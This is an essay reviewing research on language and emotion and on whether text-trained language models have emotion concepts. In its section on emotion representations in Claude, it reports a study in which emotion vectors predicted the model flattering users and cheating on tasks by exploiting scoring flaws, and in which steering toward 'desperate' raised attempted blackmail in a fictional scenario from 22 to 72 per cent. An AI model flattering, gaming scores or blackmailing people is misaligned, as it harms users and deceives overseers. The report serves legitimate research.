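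Researchers agree on how to measure colours, but there is no comparable measure for emotions. Even the colour measurements have caused problems. Martinovic and colleagues found that shades at equal distances on a standard scale are not equally easy to compare, and Garside and colleagues found that uneven spacing can be mistaken for a category. An experimenter who blends an image of a scowl into one of a wrinkled nose can measure the change in pixels, but the midpoint of that scale may not lie halfway between anger and disgust, and there may be no such halfway point.

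Colour tasks also have right answers, which are the same whatever language the volunteer speaks. But when Himba participants put a scowling face in the "wrong" pile, they are wrong only by the standard of the people who posed and labelled the photographs, and the dispute is about whether that standard is universal.

The difference from colour is greater for emotions that people feel. An experimenter can show a Russian speaker and an English speaker the same blue square, but can't give them the same pounding heart. Two people who hear the same insult also have different bodies and histories. Using a word may even change the bodily state that a person is using it to interpret. When Kassam and Mendes had angry volunteers rate their emotions, doing so altered the volunteers' circulation. Saying *siniy* does not change the square on the screen, so colour experimenters can vary the word while holding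 the stimulus constant, which is often impossible with felt emotion.

Constructionists would expect colour research to underestimate how much words matter for emotion. On their "glue" argument, people should need words more to group instances of anger than to group blues, which look alike. If that is right, the small and unreliable effects found for colour are weak evidence against the constructionist account of emotion. But by the same reasoning, constructionists can't count positive results from colour as support for their stronger claims.

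## Studies of emotion concepts in models trained on text

People who have been blind from birth know fairly well which colours are similar, such as red and orange. They must have learned this from the way sighted people talk. Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, use this example to ask whether someone could also learn about emotions from language alone. They could not test this on people, because everyone who learns to talk also has a body that feels pleasure and displeasure. A language model trained only on text has no such body, so whatever it has learned about anger must come from what people wrote.

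If words are the "glue" of emotion concepts, as constructionists claim, the way people use those words should carry a good deal of information about emotions. But finding this information in text is weak evidence for constructionism by itself. Someone could learn a lot about storms from old newspapers, though writing about storms doesn't help to cause them. Similarly, a model could learn a lot about emotions from accurate reports even if words only described emotions that had formed without them, as the non-interactive reading holds.

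### Where people feel fear, according to written Italian

The simplest models trained on text represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it occurs, on the principle that a word's contexts roughly indicate its meaning. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "anger" and "rage", get similar lists. These models cannot write or answer questions.

*Embodied language of emotions* compared one such model with people. The researchers telephoned 126 Italians, of whom 31 had been blind from birth, 32 had lost their sight later, 32 had some remaining vision and 31 were sighted. They named fifteen emotions one at a time, suggested that people recall occasions when they had felt each one, and asked where in the body they felt it. The answers covered fourteen areas, including the head, hands, belly and whole body. The researchers then measured how close the name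 of each emotion was to the name of each body part in a model trained on Italian text.

People's answers agreed modestly with the model. The correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.29 for the sighted group and between 0.37 and 0.40 for the other three. Text therefore carried some information about where people feel emotions, but much less than other people's answers did, since the correlations between the four groups were all above 0.79.

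The three groups with impaired sight matched the text more closely than the sighted group did. The researchers suggest that language makes up for what blind people cannot see of other people's emotions. A second analysis, which accounted for the same emotions and body parts recurring throughout the data, confirmed the difference only for people blind from birth.

The researchers conclude that the bodily sensations of emotion are partly grounded in linguistic experience, but the sensations could instead shape the language. Italians may write about fear and shivering together because frightened people shiver. Some participants may also have repeated familiar expressions without recalling how the emotion felt, and the researchers acknowledge they could not tell whether participants re-enacted the emotions during the call.

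These doubts affect the study's conclusions about people more than its conclusions about text. Whichever way the influence runs, a learner without a body could have learned something about where people feel fear by reading Italian. It might have learned more than this model did, because a word model leaves out the sentences in which people describe their sensations at length.

### Twenty-seven emotions on Reddit

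Li and colleagues, including Lindquist, connected constructionist theory to language models more directly. They studied RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to predict missing words in a huge collection of text. RoBERTa is small by current standards and cannot hold a conversation, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what constructionists hoped to learn from models.

The researchers used a public collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, such as remorse and gratitude. For each emotion, they trained a prompt, a string of artificial symbols that accompanies the comment, until the model answered "yes" to comments expressing the emotion and "no" to the others. They changed only the prompts, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned from text. On new comments, its accuracy ranged from 68 per cent for "realization"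 to 96 per cent for gratitude. It was more accurate for emotions whose labels people had agreed on more often. Gratitude may also have been easy because grateful people often write "thanks".

The prompts did not have to contain emotion words, or anything a person could read, so the model could pick out remorseful comments without receiving the word "remorse". But people had used that word to decide which comments belonged together, and Li and colleagues trained the prompts on those decisions. The names therefore still helped determine some of the grouping, much as nonsense words did for the adults who learned to sort chimpanzees' expressions.

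To find out what the model had learned, the researchers asked people to rate each emotion on fourteen attributes. These were pleasantness, arousal, six measures of resemblance to typical facial expressions, and six features of the situation that leads to the emotion. The researchers then searched the model's 36,864 artificial neurons, the simple units that do its processing, for ones whose activity tracked each attribute. A neuron that tracked pleasantness would respond similarly to the prompts for grief and remorse but differently to the prompt for gratitude. The researchers found such neurons for all fourteen attributes, spread throughout the model.

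They then switched off the units that best followed an attribute and gave the model the comments again. The model lost more accuracy than when they switched off the same number of units at random. The effect was clearest with 4,000 units, about a ninth of the total. It was reliable for twelve attributes but not for resemblance to a disgusted face or for one attribute about situations.

This shows that the model used the units, but not that it used them *as* knowledge about pleasantness or the other attributes. A unit that follows an attribute necessarily responds differently to different prompts, whereas many randomly chosen units may hardly distinguish between them. Switching off the units that follow attributes could therefore do more damage whatever they represent. A fairer comparison would have used units that distinguished the prompts equally well without following any of the fourteen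 attributes. This objection is less worrying because the attributes that mattered most when 61 people judged how similar the emotions were also tended to be those whose units mattered most to the model (average correlation 0.47).

Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge from language is enough, at least in principle, to tell emotions apart in meaningful contexts. This seems right for written comments, where the task resembles perceiving an emotion in someone else. They also say that their results cannot show whether *feelings* depend on language. The researchers hoped to contribute to the debate over whether human language "only superficially conveys" emotions, but their results cannot settle it, because RoBERTa would have learned just as much from text that merely reported emotions accurately.

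### Pleasantness, arousal and sensations inside the body

Pleasantness is among the things that models learn best from text. This may be surprising, since constructionists hold that core affect (pleasantness and arousal) needs no language, and the models have no body.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of thousands of English words with existing ratings by people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text before later refinement, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. The ratings covered pleasantness, arousal and several other general properties, as well as how much people experience each thing through six senses, including interoception, and through actions with five parts of the body. When asked how much "you"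 experience something, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it.

The models' ratings of pleasantness correlated with the average human ratings at between 0.78 and 0.93. For arousal, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini reached about 0.65. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a second set of human ratings, the correlations for arousal fell to 0.47 for GPT-3.5, 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Gemini, while those for pleasantness fell much less, except in PaLM. People also agree less about arousal, with the two sets of human ratings correlating at about 0.6, compared with more than 0.9 for pleasantness.

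The researchers also compared how well a model agreed with an individual person and how well two people agreed with each other. The table shows the gap in standard deviations. A positive number means that the model agreed with people less than they agreed with one another.

| Model | Learned from | Pleasantness | Arousal | Interoception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | −0.61 | −0.48 | 1.84 |
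| GPT-4 | Text and images | −0.79 | −0.46 | 0.11 |
| PaLM | Text | −0.17 | −0.36 | 3.46 |
| Gemini | Text and images | −0.49 | −0.49 | 4.06 |

All four models agreed with a typical person about pleasantness and arousal at least as well as another person did. One person may dislike the word "dentist" because of a bad experience, but a model that has learned from millions of writers is likely to give a rating closer to the average. An average usually agrees better with each individual than another individual does, so this result does not mean that the models understood pleasantness better than people do.

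The models did much worse on interoception, except for GPT-4, whose ratings agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues think that training on images helped GPT-4, because its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on properties related to vision. That explanation is reasonable for those properties but works less well for interoception, because Gemini was also trained on images and was further from the human ratings than PaLM. The companies also published few details of how they trained these models, so GPT-4 may have improved for other reasons, such as training on more text. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later open, text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. If so, a model may not need images to predict these ratings.

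The interoceptive results are also only partly relevant to emotion, because the word list included "advisor", "habit" and "hoof" as well as emotion words. A model could do badly on the whole list and still correctly rate fear as something people feel inside their bodies. Xu and colleagues did not report results for emotion words alone, which would be a more useful test here. They collected the OpenAI ratings in spring 2023, so their results describe models that are now several generations old.

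Later work suggests that the poor sensory ratings can be improved. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu and colleagues found that models predicted people's sensory and motor ratings substantially better after further training on some of those ratings. Perhaps the models already had most of the relevant information and learned how to use it. Or perhaps the human ratings supplied information missing from the text, in which case the improvement came partly from people's bodily experience.

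People also do more when they think about a concept unprompted than when they rate it. In a property-generation experiment, people receive a word such as "freedom" and list whatever properties come to mind. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two such experiments with 21 language models. For abstract concepts, the properties the models listed consistently differed from people's in how they drew on bodily, emotional and social experience. The difference was smaller when the models only rated the concepts.

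This difference between listing and rating matters for emotions because, as *The Grounding Gap* notes, a 2024 experiment found that people rely more on sensations inside the body for emotion concepts than for other abstract concepts. A model might therefore answer correctly when asked whether sadness feels heavy, but not mention heaviness when asked what sadness is. A prompt may bring out knowledge that the model would otherwise not use, much as the people with alexithymia read faces better once they had emotion words.

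### Emotion representations in Claude

Ratings and lists of properties show what a model produces, but not whether it represents emotions internally or whether such representations affect anything except its descriptions of emotion. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to answer these questions by examining Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026), psychologists outside the company, describe and critique the findings.

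As a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers call a pattern in these numbers that reliably accompanies a concept the vector for that concept. Sofroniew and colleagues found vectors for 171 emotion concepts, including desperation, curiosity and frustration. These vectors tracked how pleasant or unpleasant a conversation was and predicted some of the model's behaviour, including whether it flattered users or cheated on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

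A pattern could predict behaviour without influencing it, so the researchers also altered the patterns while the model was running, a technique known as steering. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Without steering, it attempted blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and weakened the "calm" one, the rate rose to 72 per cent, and when they steered the model the other way, it fell to zero.

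This is better evidence of a causal role than Li and colleagues had. Switching off units can make a model worse at a task for many reasons, but general damage would be unlikely to make blackmail more common under one change and eliminate it under the opposite change. RoBERTa had learned which comments express remorse, and Claude had apparently also learned how desperate people behave. It could have learned this from novels and news reports, which often describe desperate people doing things they would not do when calm.

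Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels desperate, and they leave aside whether it is conscious.

Goldenberg and Gross do not think the findings justify this term, though they do not object that Claude lacks a body or conscious feelings. Their first objection is that a person's fear varies from one occasion to the next, including in the brain, as constructionists also hold. They argue that a consistent pattern for fear looks more like learned knowledge of what "fear" means than like an emotional state. The contrast with the brain may be partly due to the methods. Researchers who search for whatever consistently accompanies a concept will find a consistent pattern if one exists, and they may overlook how the rest of the model's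 activity varies from one frightening conversation to another. They would have to measure that variation too to compare Claude with a person.

The second objection is that emotions reorganise how a person thinks. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the person to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's emotion patterns affect what the model writes as any other feature of the context does, but do not comparably reorganise its processing, because the structure of the computation is the same each time.

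This argument dismisses effects on attention too quickly. A model's structure is fixed once training ends, but the weight it gives to each earlier part of a conversation depends on the conversation. A "fear" pattern could in principle make it give more weight to the threatening parts, though Goldenberg and Gross report no experiment that tests this. Their case about duration is stronger, because changing a model's answer in one scenario does not show that the change would last through a long task and fade once the threat was over, as a person's fear does. They propose looking for lasting changes in attention, in processing speed and in how likely the model is to respond in particular ways. Such tests would show whether the patterns do more than represent the meanings of emotion words.

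### Other models

Researchers outside Anthropic have found some evidence of similar representations in other models, which makes the findings about Claude somewhat more convincing. A forum post, *When emotion descriptors fail*, describes work by Wang and colleagues, who looked for the components of a model that produce emotional expression in its output and called them "emotion circuits". The researchers who compared 21 models on listing properties also looked inside Gemma, Google's openly available family of models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each active only some of the time. Some of these features related to the senses and movement, to internal states and to social life.

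The internal-state features in Gemma help interpret the earlier results. If a model has such features and still lists properties unlike those people list, the reason may be less that it lacks information about the body than that it tends not to use it. But a feature that is active when a text mentions hunger may represent little more than the topic of hunger, so finding one does not show how much the model has learned about what hunger is like.

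*Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B*, another forum post, examines Anthropic's finding in a much smaller model and explains why the form of the representations matters. If the patterns for "excited" and "calm" differ without sharing an underlying dimension such as arousal, steering might work for the emotions researchers tested and fail for others. If the patterns do share such dimensions, researchers could predict the effects of steering on emotions they had not tested. For example, steering along arousal should make a sad response more agitated. Such tests would help distinguish a model that has learned how emotions relate to one another from one that has learned a separate pattern for each emotion word.

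### Learning from more than text

Many current language models have learned from more than text. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well in 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can also process images. A model that has seen captioned photographs could have learned from them that angry people often scowl, so researchers who find this knowledge in Claude cannot assume that it came from words. Some newer models also learn from recorded sound, including tones of voice. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest comparing models trained on different combinations of text, images and sound to find out what each contributes. This would be particularly useful for emotions, since people convey so much of them through the face and voice.

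Even a model that has read nothing but text usually goes through a second stage of training, in which people show it good answers or rate its own. Xu and colleagues point out that these people may bring in knowledge they did not get from language. A rater who has been bereaved may prefer a reply that describes grief accurately, and the model will learn from her preference. Xu and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because developers normally limit how much this stage changes the model. But its size is hard to check in commercial models, because companies only partly describe how they train them.

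Ciaccio and Rinaldi raise the more basic difficulty that language may already contain a great deal of sensory information. Everyone who wrote a model's training text had a body, and many of them described what they felt. A model trained only on text has no sensations of its own, but it has access to millions of descriptions of other people's. Its success at rating pleasantness therefore cannot show that knowledge of pleasantness could exist if no one had ever felt it.

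These models are also a poor guide to how people learn because they train on so much text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-3.5, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A child hears a tiny fraction of that before she can tell anger from fear, and she hears much of it while somebody in the room is angry or frightened.

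## What each reading credits to a text-trained model

A model trained only on text has learned how people use the word "anger", including that angry people go red and clench their fists, but it has no body. Psychologists developed the four views of language and emotion to explain people, who have both words and bodies. Few supporters of any view have written about language models, so most of the following conclusions are inferences from the views. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that people have asked similar questions about animals and infants. Those cases are the reverse of this one, since an infant has feelings but lacks words.

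The model considered here has learned from written text alone, which keeps the question simple. Real models have usually also learned from images or from people who rate their answers.

### The four readings applied

On the non-interactive reading, words only name emotions that form without them, so a text-trained model has a record, possibly an excellent one, of emotion labels and what people wrote when they used them. A basic emotion theorist can credit the model with the concept of anger, because she thinks that knowing about anger is separate from the evolved response. But she would find no instances of anger in the model, and a larger vocabulary would not bring it closer to having one. In her view, anger was a natural category before anybody named it. The model has learned where people draw the category's boundaries, but it can't check them against facial expressions or heart rates.

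On the causal reading, a text-trained model has words that can influence emotions but no feelings of its own for them to influence. When a friend tells a tired woman that she sounds resentful, the word affects the irritation she has felt all week. The model has the word "resentment" and its links to colleagues, unfair shares of work and long silences, but no irritation for the word to affect. Its words can still influence other people's emotions. In *How the Brain Creates Emotions*, a 2018 MIT conversation about artificial intelligence, Barrett pointed out that a speaker's words can change how fast her listeners breathe. A user who reads "You sound resentful" on a screen may therefore become resentful, but the resentment is hers, not the model's. A model that talks to millions of people could also gradually change which episodes they call resentment, and so influence the category.

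On the constitutive reading, every instance of anger contains the word or its meaning, so a text-trained model has one ingredient of anger but lacks the others. Barrett and Lindquist's work suggests overall that the ingredients are concepts, which words mainly help people to build and use. If so, the model gets little credit for the words themselves, and its credit depends on whether the knowledge it has built from them amounts to a concept.

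On the deterministic reading, language by itself fixes which emotions people have. Learning English should then give someone the emotions of English speakers, and a model that has read more English than any person should have all of them. This is hard to believe, which is another reason to doubt determinism. A determinist could reply that language fixes emotions only in creatures that already feel something, but then emotions depend on feeling as well as language.

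### Partial concepts and missing emotions

Lindquist holds that language is "necessary, but not sufficient" for emotion because affect is also essential, so her view avoids the determinist's conclusion. In her 2017 review, *The role of language in emotion*, she describes anger as a state with feelings (displeasure, a flushed face), an object (a colleague's rude comment) and a readiness to act (an urge to retaliate). A model can represent the rude comment and write an insult in reply, but nobody has shown that it has anything like the feelings.

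Lindquist's position implies that the model has no felt instances of emotion unless something in it plays the role of affect. If emotions are compounds, as the comparison with table salt implies, having two of the three ingredients doesn't give the model two thirds of an emotion, just as someone who has only sodium has no salt.

A person's concept of an emotion can be more or less detailed. In their 2015 article, *The role of language in emotion*, Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack suggest that people with alexithymia may know relatively little about specific emotions. Some may have a single concept of negativity instead of separate concepts of anger, disgust and fear. If a person can have a sparse concept of fear, so could a text-trained model, though the model might know hundreds of situations that frighten people and lack any memory of a knot in the stomach.

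Emotion perception is a harder case. An onlooker can see fear in someone on a roller coaster without feeling any, and a model that recognises grief in a widow's letter may do something similar. A constructionist could call this a limited form of emotion perception. She could also deny that it is perception, because Lindquist's claim about necessary ingredients covers perceptions as well as experiences. If a user sees anger in a model's curt reply, however, the user is the one perceiving emotion, as is a scientist who sees fear in a fly.

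### A word with nothing to bind

One argument would deny a text-trained model even partial credit for emotion concepts. Lindquist and her co-authors draw on the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory that thinking of something involves partly re-enacting earlier experiences of it. If the word "anger" is the glue that holds such experiences together, the model has no experiences for it to hold together, so it would have the word without the concept.

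In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, so she would never find out what any of them meant. A language model trained only on text has the same problem, even though its training data contains far more than a dictionary. It can connect "anger" to "rage", "insult" and "flushed", but it cannot connect any of these words to an actual flushed face.

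Barsalou and his colleagues also proposed, in 2008, that hearing a word first brings associated words to mind. These associations may be enough for easy tasks, whereas deeper understanding requires re-enactment. If this is right, a text-trained model might have only the quick, shallow associations and not the re-enactment. It would do well on tasks that people can also do by association, but that success would be little evidence that it understood anger.

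Barrett and Lida raise a further difficulty. They think the brain's basic job is to regulate an animal's energy as it moves through its surroundings, not to build knowledge about the world. A brain creates a category of fear partly to prepare the heart, lungs and muscles for what may happen next. A text-trained model also learns by prediction, as constructionists think the brain does, but its predictions are tested only against what somebody wrote next, whereas a person's can be tested against her own heartbeat. So even if the model knew everything people know about fear, it would not use that knowledge to regulate a body.

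### Knowledge that people get from one another

The argument about glue works only if emotion concepts consist entirely of re-enacted experiences, and Lindquist and her co-authors do not think they do. In the 2015 article, they write that these concepts also contain propositional knowledge, which a person can put in a sentence, such as that sadness is about loss. They think people may acquire this knowledge from their culture and then add to it through their own losses. They also distinguish what someone learns from other people from what she learns through personal experience. The model has an enormous amount of the first kind of knowledge and none of the second.

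Much of what people know about emotions is also about situations. Lindquist and her co-authors cite research by Christine Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues on how the brain represents fear in different contexts. Fear of a social threat involved brain regions that people use to work out what others are thinking, while fear of a physical threat involved regions for attention and for planning movements. So knowing about the fear of humiliation partly means knowing about audiences and reputations, and novels contain plenty of that knowledge.

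Constructionists have a particular reason to accept this reply, since they think something abstract, such as a goal, unites instances of anger. Descriptions of a father shouting at a computer and a mother going quiet after an insult may preserve that shared feature, even though they leave out the bodily sensations. If those sensations vary so much between instances, it is odd to insist that a concept of anger is empty without them.

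Barrett and Lida could answer that a goal such as avoiding harm is itself a summary that the brain makes from signals about the body, its movements and its surroundings. The model would then have the summary without the signals. But someone can know a country's average income without having seen a payslip, even though she knows less than the statistician who collected the data and could not update the figure herself. I think "partial credit" is also the fairest description of the model's knowledge, unless people understand every description by re-enacting it. In that case, the model may have less of the propositional knowledge than its answers suggest.

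*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a similar position that Taniguchi and colleagues hold about knowledge in general. They argue that language models predict a collective summary of how people represent the world, rather than any individual's representation. This seems a reasonable description of what a text-trained model knows about anger. The model may have learned what English speakers' concepts of anger have in common, and it could recognise that a writer who finds anger pleasant is unusual, but it has no anger of its own to compare with hers. The summary may also be poorer for sensations inside the body than for colours or furniture, because people can't point to a sensation in someone else's stomach and agree on its name.

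### Deferring to other speakers

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave a different reason for crediting people with concepts they only partly understand. In 1979 he imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge argued that the man had been thinking about arthritis all along, because he belonged to a community that used the word in a certain way and he deferred to those who knew more. If he had grown up in a community that also used "arthritis" for some pains in the thigh, he would have had a different belief, which could have been true, even if nothing inside his body had been different.

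People also defer in this way about emotions. A teenager who has never been jealous can wonder whether her brother is jealous, and she means what other English speakers mean by the word. A text-trained model also learned the word from English speakers, and training adjusted the model whenever its predictions differed from what they wrote. If having the concept of anger requires learning it from a community that talks about anger, the model meets this condition better than a child who groups quarrels without help.

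But something can conform to other people's usage without deferring to them. An engineer can adjust a thermometer to match a better one, but the thermometer doesn't believe that it was wrong. The man in Burge's example defers because he thinks that he and his doctor are talking about the same disease and that the doctor knows more about it. A model can write "You're right, I misused that word", but whether that counts as deferring depends on whether the model has beliefs, which is as controversial as whether it has concepts.

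Burge was also explaining what the man's beliefs are about. Someone can have beliefs about arthritis without being able to diagnose it. Constructionists, however, use "concept" in a more practical sense, to mean knowledge that a brain can use to make fear out of a pounding heart. Deference could show that the model's word "fear" refers to the same category as ours without showing that the model has that knowledge.

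If emotion categories are socially real in the way that money is, the community could also decide whether a model's own states belong to them. At MIT, Barrett listed salt, shells, paper and Bitcoin among the things people have treated as money. By analogy, people might one day agree to count a chatbot's outburst as anger. But money can change its material because electronic records work as well as shells for buying and selling. If emotion categories help a brain regulate its body, as Barrett and Lida think, nothing that happens in a chatbot can serve that function, and agreeing to call its outburst anger would not change that.

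### Mary and the colours that blind people know

Blind people's knowledge of colour is the best evidence that someone can learn a lot about an experience without having it. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a young blind girl called Kelli who knew that objects have colours and ideas do not. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults reasoned similarly about which kinds of things tend to be the same colour. Both groups thought, for example, that two lemons were more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and they extended this reasoning to made-up objects. So the blind participants understood something about why things have the colours they do, beyond knowing phrases such as "yellow lemon".

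But blind people may not use this knowledge as sighted people do. In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill found that colour influenced how sighted people judged the similarity of fruits and vegetables, but not how people blind from birth judged it, even when they knew the colours. This resembles the finding that language models come closer to people when rating the bodily side of a concept than when listing its properties unprompted.

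The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a more extreme case in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson argued that when she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. He concluded that physics leaves out some facts, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary learns no new fact but gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by sight.

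We don't need to settle that dispute to apply the example to emotions. Mary could think and reason about red while she was in the room, which supports giving a text-trained model some credit for the concept of anger. On Lewis's account, she lacked the ability to call up the experience. That ability matters to constructionists because they think a brain makes emotions partly by re-enacting past sensations. Her case therefore supports crediting the model with knowledge *about* anger, but not with everything an angry person uses.

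A model is also worse off than Mary because it has no feelings to combine with what it has read. Mary could already see black, white and grey, so red was a new experience of a familiar kind. Similarly, a woman who had never been jealous would still know displeasure, agitation and the wish to keep something. Barrett thinks that people can combine concepts they already have to construct an emotion they have no word for, so this woman might be able to construct jealousy too. Blind people also have feelings, and studies cited in *Embodied language of emotions* found that they sense their own heartbeats more accurately than sighted people do.

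The closest real case to a Mary of fear is SM, the woman without a working amygdala. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues showed her live snakes and spiders, took her to a haunted house and played her frightening films. She reported little or no fear, though she knew what fear was. In 2013 they had her breathe air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, and she panicked. Her case shows that someone can know a lot about fear while hardly ever feeling it. But she had felt fear as a child, before disease damaged her brain, so she may have kept a concept that bodily experience helped build.

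### What Barrett and Lindquist have said about AI

Speaking at MIT before chatbots like Claude existed, Barrett said that engineers should give robots and other agents the basic ingredients for making whatever states their situations called for, rather than try to build in emotions, since some cultures do not even have a concept of emotion. The most important ingredient, she said, was "something akin to a body", meaning several systems that the agent has to keep in balance, as a brain manages water, salt and glucose.

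She called this necessary but not sufficient for a human-like agent. She also left open whether the body had to be physical, because living things often have several ways of reaching the same result. When someone suggested that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa could get there with a representation of mental states or a target to keep in balance, she said "Sure". This was a quick answer in a live discussion, so it may not reflect her considered view.

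Barrett's main reason is that brains evolved to control bodies. But a claim about where feelings came from doesn't show that nothing else could produce them. Biologists think feathers first evolved for purposes other than flight, yet birds fly with them. Her argument is stronger if she means that affect *is* a summary of the body's condition. A system with no condition to summarise would then have no affect, however much it knew about other people's.

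Barrett has also criticised AI systems said to read emotions in faces. In *Articles by Dr. Barrett*, she summarises her 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article by saying that training algorithms on stereotyped expressions is bound to mislead. A text-trained model is given no images of faces, but it could learn the same stereotypes, since writers also tend to make angry characters scowl.

Lindquist came closer to a verdict on language models in a 2023 study of RoBERTa. She and her co-authors credited the model with knowledge of emotion concepts but left open whether feelings depend on language. This fits my inference, based on her 2017 position, that a model can have part of an emotion concept without having any emotions.

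### What might stand in for affect

Lindquist and her co-authors describe affect as a "common currency" for comparing very different things. For example, a person choosing between seeing friends and sleeping can ask which would feel better. Claude may have something similar. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), its emotion representations differ mainly along dimensions that approximate pleasantness and arousal, and steering these representations changes the model's preferences.

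Claude could represent how pleasant an emotion is without being in a pleasant state, just as a weather map can show high pressure without being under it. Claude also has separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. Those for the current speaker overlap with ones that researchers extracted from stories about other people, which suggests that Claude draws on much the same knowledge for its own side of a conversation as for a character in a story. *Functional Emotion Without Character* concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete emotions.

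In the updated theory of constructed emotion, Barrett and Lida hold that the brain computes pleasantness and arousal. If so, a model could compute them too. But a brain's sense of displeasure partly summarises the state of its own body, while Claude's representation of displeasure summarises what a text is about. A convincing stand-in for affect would have to track how things were going for the model itself.

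The neuroscientist Nicole Rust describes a more promising case in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*. Claude's "desperate" pattern became active when Claude recognised that it had used much of its computing budget for a task, and Claude then reasoned that it needed to be efficient. The parallel with Barrett's account is close, because she compares the brain to a company's finance office that has to balance what the body uses and takes in. But Claude may have learned about its budget by reading about it, as it would learn about a character's debts. Running out would also have ended only the task, whereas a body that runs out of energy dies.

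Rust, who is not a constructionist, thinks that something like emotions can exist without feelings. She compares emotion with memory, which can mean either the experience of remembering or what a laptop does when it stores a photograph. Lindquist could not accept this for emotions in her sense, because she treats the experience of affect as essential. Constructionists find more than conscious feeling missing from a text-trained model, since Barrett and colleagues deny that their theory explains only feelings. A model that somehow felt displeasure but had nothing to regulate would still lack much of what they mean by an emotion.

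Reward is another possible stand-in. Barrett describes it as what happens when the body returns to balance, and developers train many models with numerical rewards. But in most current systems, these rewards change the model during training and are absent when it answers a user. They are more like the selective breeding that made dogs friendly than the pleasure a dog gets from eating.

Barrett has remarked that a brain only needs to have had a body at some point. She was thinking of phantom limb pain, in which the brain recreates sensations from a missing limb. A person with phantom pain recreates patterns that her own limb once produced, while a text-trained model has only other people's descriptions of such patterns. This difference weakens the argument that the model inherits a body at second hand because everyone who wrote its training text had one.

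Researchers could look for a state that tracks a model's own resources even when the text is about something else, and that lasts from one task to the next. They could then hold that state constant and vary which concept is prominent. If the model became cautious when the concept was fear and hostile when it was anger, it would have at least the structure that constructionists attribute to emotions, in which one general state becomes different emotions depending on the concept. This result would not settle whether the model felt anything.

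### The verdicts

The table summarises what each reading implies for a model that has learned only from text and has no stand-in for affect. The constitutive reading has two rows because the model's words contribute more if they are ingredients of emotion than if they only support concepts. The column on instances covers emotions the model might feel, since it could learn to recognise emotions in writing on any of these readings.

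| Reading | Emotion concepts | Emotion instances | Emotion categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive: words only name emotions | Knowledge about emotions, drawn from labels and reports | None, and more words would not help | It knows the names of groups that exist without them |
| Causal: words influence emotions from outside | Much of the knowledge that shapes people's emotions | None, because it has no emotion for words to shape | It knows the groups and can influence how people draw them |
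| Constitutive, with words as ingredients | Partial: words and knowledge of situations, without re-enacted sensations | None, though it has one of the ingredients | It knows the groups, but its own states do not belong to them |
| Constitutive, with concepts as ingredients and words as support | Partial, with credit for the knowledge and little for the words themselves | None, and its share of the conceptual ingredient is incomplete | It knows the groups, but its own states do not belong to them |
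| Deterministic: language alone fixes emotions | Nearly complete | All the emotions that its languages encode | Complete for the languages it has learned |
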